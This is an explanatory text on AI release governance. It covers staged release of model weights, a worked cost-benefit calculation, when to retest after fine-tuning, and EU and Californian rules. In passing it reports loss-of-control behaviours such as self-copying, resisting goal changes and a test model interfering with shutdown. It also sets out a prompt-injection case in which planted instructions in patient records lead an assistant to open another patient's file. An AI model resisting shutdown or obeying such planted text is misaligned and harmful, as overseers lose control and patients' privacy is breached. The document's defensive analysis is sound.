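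The disagreement over loss of control is about whether publishing a model's weights makes the risk worse. DeepSeek defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably guide, modify or shut down a model, and 赵 includes behaviors such as a model copying itself, resisting changes to its goals and seeking power. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out when they identify risks because they find no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than keeping a model proprietary, but they will add it if such evidence appears. Their red lines do include loss of control, so a model could still be placed in the red zone because of it.

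Their reasoning would make sense if the aim were only to compare two forms of release, because a model that tries to escape human control might also do so on its developer's servers, where it may have more computing power. But nobody can shut down every downloaded copy of a model, as a provider can with a hosted one. Concordia AI's own shutdown test, as ChinaTechNews reports it, found that the model interfered more often when the provider's protections were off. One test of one model is weak evidence, but it is enough reason to include loss of control in the review, particularly as the same tests are useful for the hosted version.

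Developers wrote or co-wrote all three procedures, and the procedures are not fully independent of one another. Concordia AI wrote the open-weight framework with Z.AI, helped write the red lines that DeepSeek uses, and evaluated a DeepSeek model at the company's request. The documents therefore agree partly because of shared authorship. An outside authority could provide a check, but in the United States even the voluntary federal review reportedly exempts open-weight models.

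### Options between closed and open

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes release as a gradient, from models that nobody outside the developer can use to weights that anyone can download. A developer unsure about publishing its weights has several options in between.

| Form of release | What it offers | What the developer can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Use of the model through an app or API | Filter requests, monitor use and withdraw the model | Users can't examine the weights or work offline |
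| Hosted fine-tuning | Customized versions on the provider's servers | Check the training data and delete a dangerous version | Fine-tuning can weaken refusals here too |
| Vetted access | Early or deeper access for selected researchers and security teams | End access, if the weights stay on its servers | The developer chooses who benefits |
| Gated download | Weights for approved users | Reject applicants | One leaked copy can make the weights public |
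| Delayed weights | Hosted access first and a public download later | Cancel the download before it happens | Some benefits arrive later |

Anthropic chose vetted access for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It gave selected organizations access to the model so that they could secure their software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). Anthropic kept control of the weights while some defenders prepared.

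Limiting downloads to approved users gives a developer less control over the weights as the number of users grows. If each user independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent, with 20 users, and more than 99 percent with 500. Gating is useful for a small group of auditors, but a developer that plans to approve hundreds of applicants should assess the model as though it were publishing the weights.

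In a staged release, a developer uses these options in sequence. Thinking Machines notes that defenders learn by working with capable models, but that each expansion of access adds people who could misuse them. It wants each stage to depend on evidence, and the stages to follow quickly enough that what defenders learn still applies to the latest models.

Z.AI used this approach for GLM-5.3 because the model's abilities could help both attackers and defenders. According to Tse and colleagues, selected security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered the model through an API. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

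For this account, Tse and colleagues cite a statement Z.AI posted on X on August 14, 2026. Z.AI also co-wrote the framework, so the example comes from the company being described. Tse and colleagues don't report how long the stages lasted, what the partners found, or what result would have led Z.AI to keep the weights private. The release shows that a developer can delay releasing its weights and still publish them, but it doesn't show whether the delay made anyone safer.

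### A worked decision over 12 months

Suppose Alder's company is choosing between publishing the weights now and offering a hosted version for three months first. It expects 10 units of benefit a month from open weights and 6 from hosting. The same unit, which could be $100,000, applies to both benefit and harm.

The company thinks there is a 5 percent chance that Alder has a severe flaw, which would cause *H* units of harm once the weights were public. It expects to catch 60 percent of such flaws during the hosted stage. If it finds one, it will keep Alder hosted for the remaining nine months. For simplicity, we assume that the flaw does no harm while Alder is hosted.

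1. *Publish at once.* Twelve months of open release bring 12 × 10 = 120 units of benefit. The expected harm is 0.05*H*, so the expected result is 120 − 0.05*H*.
2. *Start with hosting.* The first three months bring 3 × 6 = 18 units.
3. *Find the chance of each outcome.* The company catches a flaw with probability 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. It publishes the weights with probability 0.97, which includes a 0.02 chance that it has missed a flaw.
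4. *Add the remaining nine months.* They bring 90 units if the weights are public and 54 if Alder stays hosted. The expected benefit is 0.97 × 90 + 0.03 × 54 = 88.92 units.
5. *Subtract the harm.* The expected result of staging is 18 + 88.92 − 0.02*H*, or 106.92 − 0.02*H*.
6. *Find where the plans are equal.* If 120 − 0.05*H* = 106.92 − 0.02*H*, then 0.03*H* = 13.08 and *H* = 436.

Staging is better than publishing at once only if the flaw would cause more than about 436 units of harm, or $43.6 million. Of the 13.08 units that staging loses, 12 come from the three-month delay, at 4 units a month, and 1.08 come from the small chance that Alder stays hosted for the rest of the year.

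The company could also keep Alder hosted for all 12 months, which would bring 72 units. This plan is better than staging when *H* exceeds 1,746, so a staged release is the best of the three only for harms between about $44 million and $175 million.

The length of the stage also matters. Suppose the first month would catch 40 percent of severe flaws and the next two months only another 20 percent. The expected result of a one-month stage is then 115.12 − 0.03*H*. A one-month stage is better than publishing at once when *H* exceeds 244, and the three-month stage is better than the one-month stage only when *H* exceeds 820. If most discoveries come early, a company has less reason to delay for long.

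### The inputs that are hardest to know

Changing one assumption at a time shows which numbers deserve the most attention.

| Assumption | Harm above which the three-month stage is better than publishing at once |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 436 units |
| 1 percent chance of a severe flaw | 2,036 units |
| 10 percent chance of a severe flaw | 236 units |
| The stage catches 30 percent of flaws | 836 units |
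| Hosting brings 8 units a month | 218 units |

The benefits are the easiest to estimate, because the company can survey its customers and look at how people use similar models. It will still miss some people who would download Alder without contacting the company.

A worst-case test can help the company estimate the chance of a severe flaw, but it does not produce a probability. The company could look at how often similar releases revealed a serious problem within a year. With only a few comparable releases, however, it could not reliably tell a 1 percent chance from a 5 percent chance, and that difference raises the break-even point from 436 units to 2,036.

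The share of flaws that the hosted stage would catch is even harder to estimate, because the company can't count the flaws it misses. It could plant ten known flaws in a test version and see how many its security partners find, though planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

Some flaws appear only after someone fine-tunes the model, so ordinary users of a hosted version can't reveal them. If the stage caught only 5 percent of severe flaws, including it would never be the best plan. The company should then publish the weights at once if *H* is below 960 and keep Alder hosted if *H* is higher. To make the stage worthwhile, the company would have to let trusted partners modify the model as an attacker would.

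*H* is probably the most uncertain input. Estimates of the damage from a cyberattack can differ by a factor of ten or more, and putting a figure on deaths requires a value judgment that testing cannot provide. If the experts' estimates range from 100 to 5,000 units, they support every plan from immediate publication to permanent hosting. The company should also ask who bears the harm, because patients at a hospital that attackers shut down may have gained nothing from Alder.

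An average can also hide a risk that the company would refuse to take. Staging reduces the chance of publishing a severely flawed model from 5 percent to 2 percent. If the company's limit were 1 percent, it would have to reject both plans, however large the benefits.

The calculation leaves out what defenders might do during the three months. If their preparations reduced the harm from any missed flaw by a quarter, the break-even point would fall from 436 units to about 374. But if defenders did nothing and the company published the weights regardless of what it found, the stage would reduce the benefit by 12 units and prevent no harm. Before the stage begins, the company should therefore write down which findings would make it keep Alder hosted.

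## Reassessing after a change or a new use

The scope sheet for Alder, the invented coding model, lists events that should reopen its review, such as customers gaining the ability to fine-tune it. Each is a *reassessment trigger*, a change in the model, its tools, its users or its release channel that makes an earlier assessment insufficient. Some results remain valid after such a change, so the reviewer has to work out which ones depended on what changed.

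### What should trigger new tests

Tse and colleagues say a developer should retest the affected parts after a change to the training data, the later training, the architecture (the design of the network), the tools and agent abilities, or the form of release. An assessment can also go out of date while the model stays the same, as it did when more people began asking ChatGPT for personal advice. The table therefore adds new user groups and new uses to these triggers. Tse and colleagues don't match tests to triggers, so the table's last two columns are only a starting point.

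| Trigger | Tests to repeat | Results that can usually carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Knowledge in the affected subjects, including dangerous ones; leaks of private text | A separate filter's accuracy on a fixed set of texts |
| Later training | Refusals, flattery, honesty and hidden instructions; a sample of ability tests | Worst-case results, if that test used stronger training than the new version received |
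| Architecture | Nearly everything | Threat scenarios, test questions and the list of affected people |
| Tools and agent abilities | Hidden instructions, unwanted actions, and any dangerous task the tool could help with | What the model knows without tools |
| Form of release | For a move to open weights, worst-case fine-tuning and tests without filters | Results from tests that never relied on the provider's filters |
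| New user group | Its languages, its likely misunderstandings and the number of users | Most ability tests, because the weights are the same |
| New use | The task itself, judged by people who do it for a living | Dangerous-capability tests run under more favorable conditions |

Good behavior carries over less reliably than a lack of ability. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets unintentionally weakened a model's safety training. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) note in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that this happened with models fine-tuned through a provider's API as well as with downloadable ones.

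A model's abilities can also improve at little cost. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung describe research on techniques such as teaching a model to use a browser or having it choose among several of its own answers. Most of these techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

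Tse and colleagues ask for new tests only after a "material" change, but they don't define the word. A developer could run a short set of checks on every version and investigate further if the results change by more than chance would explain. If the developer draws 500 harmful requests at random for each version and the model refuses about 95 percent of them, a difference of up to 2.7 percentage points in the refusal rate between versions could easily be due to chance.

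### A clinic builds on a chat model

Suppose Linden is an open-weight chat model that its developer tested for general conversation. A clinic downloads it to keep patients' records on its own computers. The clinic fine-tunes Linden on 4,000 old letters and connects it to the records system, so that doctors can ask it to summarize a patient's history or draft a letter. This project involves four triggers for reassessment: later training, a new tool, new users and a new use.

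| Original result | After the clinic's changes | Who can test it now |
|---|---|---|
| General language ability | Probably holds, but needs a spot check | The clinic, with the developer's questions |
| Help with weapons and hacking after worst-case fine-tuning | Holds if the developer used stronger training and comparable tools | The developer |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Lapses | The clinic, with the developer's test requests |
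| Resistance to instructions hidden in web pages | Lapses, because records contain outsiders' writing | The clinic, with invented records |
| Rate of invented facts in ordinary chat | Lapses for medical summaries | The clinic's doctors |
| Leaks of private text from the training data | Probably holds for the original data; nobody has tested the letters | The clinic |
| Filters on the developer's servers | Lapses, because the download does not include them | The clinic, if it installs its own |

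The result of the worst-case test is the most reusable, because the developer already assumed that someone would put far more effort into modifying the model than the clinic did. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung suggest that developers build such "buffers" into their safety tests to allow for likely modifications, and tell customers when their changes are likely to have exceeded those buffers. Linden's developer might say that its results cover fine-tuning on up to a million documents, provided none are about dangerous pathogens.

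The records create a new way to attack the assistant. A patient could fill in a form with an instruction to open someone else's file, and the assistant might follow it. The clinic can test for this by planting such instructions in invented records. It should also have the records system limit each doctor's access, so that a successful attack exposes only files the doctor could already open.

Doctors have to compare the assistant's summaries with the full records. If they check 300 randomly chosen summaries and find no serious errors, the clinic can say with 95 percent confidence that the serious error rate is below about 1 percent. At 100 summaries a day, that could still mean about one serious error a day. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, doctors would have to check about 3,000 summaries and find no serious errors, so the clinic may prefer to have a doctor check every summary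 before relying on it.

The clinic also needs to test its changes together. Suppose the original Linden refuses 97 of 100 harmful requests, the fine-tuned version refuses 88, and the original connected to the records refuses 95. If the losses of 9 and 2 simply added up, the finished assistant, which has both changes, would refuse 86. If it refuses only 71, the combination has caused a further loss of 15 that testing each change separately would have missed.

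Overall scores can hide changes too. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) discusses comparing two versions' ability profiles or their answers to individual questions. Suppose Linden gets 90 of 100 medical questions right both before and after fine-tuning, but only two of its ten mistakes are the same. It now gets eight questions wrong that it used to get right, and one of them might concern a drug dose.

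### Dividing the work

Neither side could do all of this alone. Linden's developer has no patient records and may not know that the clinic exists. The clinic knows little about how the developer trained Linden and probably employs no specialist in attacking AI models. Barrett and colleagues' principle that the better-placed party should assess each risk determines who does the work in most rows of the table. For refusals, the two have to share the work, with the developer supplying the test requests and the clinic running them.

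If the clinic had instead fine-tuned a hosted version of Linden, the developer could monitor the assistant and keep its filters in place, but it might also see patients' data. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung point out that a customer working through an API may be less able to find and fix problems than one who has the weights.

In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models must tell companies that build on them about a model's abilities and limits. Under the EU's code of practice, these companies can request more information if they explain why they need it, and Freshfields' *The final general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that the developer normally has at most 14 days to answer. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers of free, open-source models may be exempt from the basic duty to inform unless the model poses systemic risk. The clinic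 could therefore have less right to information about a model it downloads than about one it rents.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, who work at GovAI, compare three ways for governments to deal with risks from modified models.

One option is to regulate downstream developers directly, such as by requiring them to register, update the model's documentation or test their version. A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification itself. But there are a great many downstream developers. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Small companies would find the rules hardest to afford, some developers might ignore them, and others might lack the access or information to comply.

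Governments could instead make the original developer responsible for reducing the risk by testing likely modifications, vetting customers or restricting fine-tuning. This keeps the number of regulated companies small and builds on what several developers already do. But it also gives developers a reason to forbid useful modifications or watch their customers closely. Many of these measures would be impractical for open-weight models, and nobody can predict every modification.

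The third option is to issue voluntary guidance or clarify how negligence law applies. It costs the least and can cover harms that regulators did not foresee. But guidance is easy to ignore, and a patient who sues would struggle to prove which company's carelessness caused the injury.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung recommend issuing guidance now and, wherever governments regulate original developers, requiring those developers to address modifications. Rules for downstream developers would come later, if modified models continued to cause harm. They sketch rules that would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the downstream developer either knowingly altered its safeguards significantly or had other reason to believe the risk might be unacceptable.

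This would spare most clinics, but it would favor those that don't test. A clinic that accidentally weakened Linden's refusals and never checked them would not have altered them knowingly, and might have no reason to suspect a problem. Testing could reveal the problem and give the clinic new duties. Requiring a brief check after any fine-tuning of a regulated model would remove the advantage of not testing, though it would apply to many more companies.

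### When a modifier takes on legal duties

Under EU law, someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become its provider. According to European Commission guidelines (2025), this happens only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is whether the modification used more than a third as much *training compute* (the number of calculations used in training) as the original model.

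For a given model, training compute rises roughly in proportion to the amount of text. If Linden's developer trained it on 6 trillion words, the clinic would have to fine-tune it on more than 2 trillion words to cross the threshold. The clinic's 4,000 letters, at 500 words each, contain 2 million words, a millionth of that amount.

A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed one. This is a third of 10^25 calculations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

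A company whose modification reaches the threshold has to document only that modification and the data used for it. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modified version counts as posing it too, so the company must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risk. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. It acknowledges that few modifications may reach the threshold now and says its approach may change.

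The one-third compute threshold is easy to apply but does not track danger closely. Attackers can remove trained refusals with far less than a third of the original compute. The guidelines call the figure "indicative", which leaves room to treat a smaller but dangerous modification as significant. The FAQ states with less qualification that a modifier becomes a provider at that threshold, though it adds that each case needs its own assessment and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. Measuring changes in the model's behavior, which Pacchiardi and colleagues explore, would track danger more closely. It would also be more expensive, and a modifier would have to run the tests before it knew whether the duties applied.

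The clinic may have other duties even though it is far below the threshold. The Commission distinguishes between the provider of a model and the provider of a system built on it, and the clinic may be a system provider. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that using a system in an area the Act classes as high-risk can create new obligations. Using it to decide how urgently patients need care could create them, though drafting letters might not.

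California's SB 53 applies to fewer of the people and companies that modify models. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes its rule that a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when deploying a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The National Law Review explains that a frontier developer is someone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. A clinic that fine-tunes someone else's model has not trained a model on that scale. The California Legislature accepts in the text of the law that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that it may then need to legislate again.

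Another California law covers more companies but requires less of them. A developer that offers Californians a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, must publish information about its training data, according to the summary printed with the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). That information would help the clinic learn where a model came from, but not whether its refusals still work.

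### What model cards leave out

Without a right to information, someone who builds on open weights depends mainly on the model card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. Of these, 498 had a card, 425 stated a license, and 376 had safety-specific fields, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do with the model. More popular models were not better documented.

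The count of 376 probably overstates how many cards contain safety information. Chae and colleagues searched for keywords, including "environment", "availability" and words beginning with "capabilit", so a card that only promotes a model's capabilities would match their category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The researchers' more serious criticisms are that developers often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without saying what they tested or when the protections failed, and rarely disclose whether the model was trained on another model's answers. Without that disclosure, a downstream developer can't tell where the model's refusal behavior came from.

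Chae and colleagues propose a *safety card* to fill these gaps. It records the other models used to develop the model, including any that generated its training examples or judged its answers, and how the developer trained it to behave safely. It reports what the model did when testers made harmful requests directly, reworded them, presented them as fiction or built up to them over several messages. It also lists known failures and anything the developer did not test.

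The safety card would apply only to the exact release it describes. Anyone who fine-tunes the model would have to at least spot-check the main safety scenarios, then update or replace the card. The clinic could keep Linden's ancestry section, add its own letters as a new source, and mark the refusal results as out of date until it had repeated the tests.

Chae and colleagues also want use policies to have legal force. They calculate that 61.4 percent of the 500 models use permissive open-source licenses. These grant such broad rights that a separate policy may have no effect, particularly if users never agreed to it. The researchers have therefore drafted a version of the popular Apache license with a use policy attached. The European Commission leaves room for this by allowing free and open-source licenses to include proportionate safety restrictions.

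Critics could object that long disclosure forms cost money and often go unread. Chae and colleagues reply that this is mainly a problem with consumers, and that people who build on models have the technical skill to use the information. Software companies have that skill, but clinics have less of it. The proposed card also has dozens of entries, and a volunteer who shares a modified model may leave most of them blank.

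Developers could also describe their own models too favorably or ignore the rules. Chae and colleagues suggest outside audits, reminders at the point of download, and having sites such as Hugging Face remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. These measures would mostly affect people who care about their reputation or need the site. The researchers leave open whether better documentation reduces misuse, so the best reason to adopt the card for now is that honest developers who modify a model could use it to see which tests to repeat.

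### Learning about new uses

A developer can't reassess a use it doesn't know about. The provider of a hosted model can take a random sample of requests each month, have another model sort them by task, and look for categories that are growing. If requests containing medical records rose from 0.2 to 3 percent of Linden's hosted traffic, the developer would have good reason to include that use in its next review.

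Such samples have gaps. The conversations OpenAI used to test deployment simulation, for example, left out API traffic, so they would not have included a clinic's use of the model through the API. Even a complete record of conversations would not show whether a doctor corrected a faulty summary or acted on it.

Incident reports can show what happened after a model was changed or put to a new use. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm caused by downstream developers. They suggest that it may be difficult to prove a modification caused the harm, and that journalists usually write about the product instead of the model inside it. A useful incident report would therefore name the original model and its version, and describe any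 fine-tuning and the tools in use.

The developer of an open-weight model has to rely on indirect signals. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of similar hosted models, examining modified versions that people post publicly, and sharing warnings with other developers. Developers can also embed a fingerprint in the weights to help trace a modified copy to its source, though a determined person can defeat it.

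These signals overrepresent uses that people don't mind showing. Someone who downloads a model to avoid a provider's filters won't appear in the provider's records, and neither will a clinic that keeps its version private for good reasons. Tse and colleagues report that restrictions on the original model often disappear when people upload modified versions, so public copies are also a poor guide to what their makers agreed to. Linden's developer could learn more by giving downstream developers a simple way to report problems and promising to answer their reports.

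### Bringing findings into the next review

Suppose instructions in a patient's form cause the clinic's assistant to open another patient's file. The clinic disconnects the assistant from its records and tells Linden's developer what happened, without sending any patient data. The developer tests the original Linden on invented records that contain similar instructions and confirms that it has the same weakness. The developer then warns other downstream developers, adds "medical records connected by customers" to the tools on its scope sheet, and adds the invented records to the tests for the next version.

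Some formal frameworks provide for reassessment. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies following the EU code must specify before release what will trigger an evaluation, and must continue monitoring afterwards. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a draft based mainly on that code, has separate sections on monitoring after release and on updating the report about a model. The developer should also correct Linden's existing model card, because people will keep downloading the old version.

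When the improved Linden comes out, the clinic can get the repair only by fine-tuning the new version on its letters and reconnecting the records, which could weaken the protection again. If it has kept the harmful requests, invented records and doctor-checked summaries from its earlier tests, it can repeat those tests on the new assistant before any doctor uses it.
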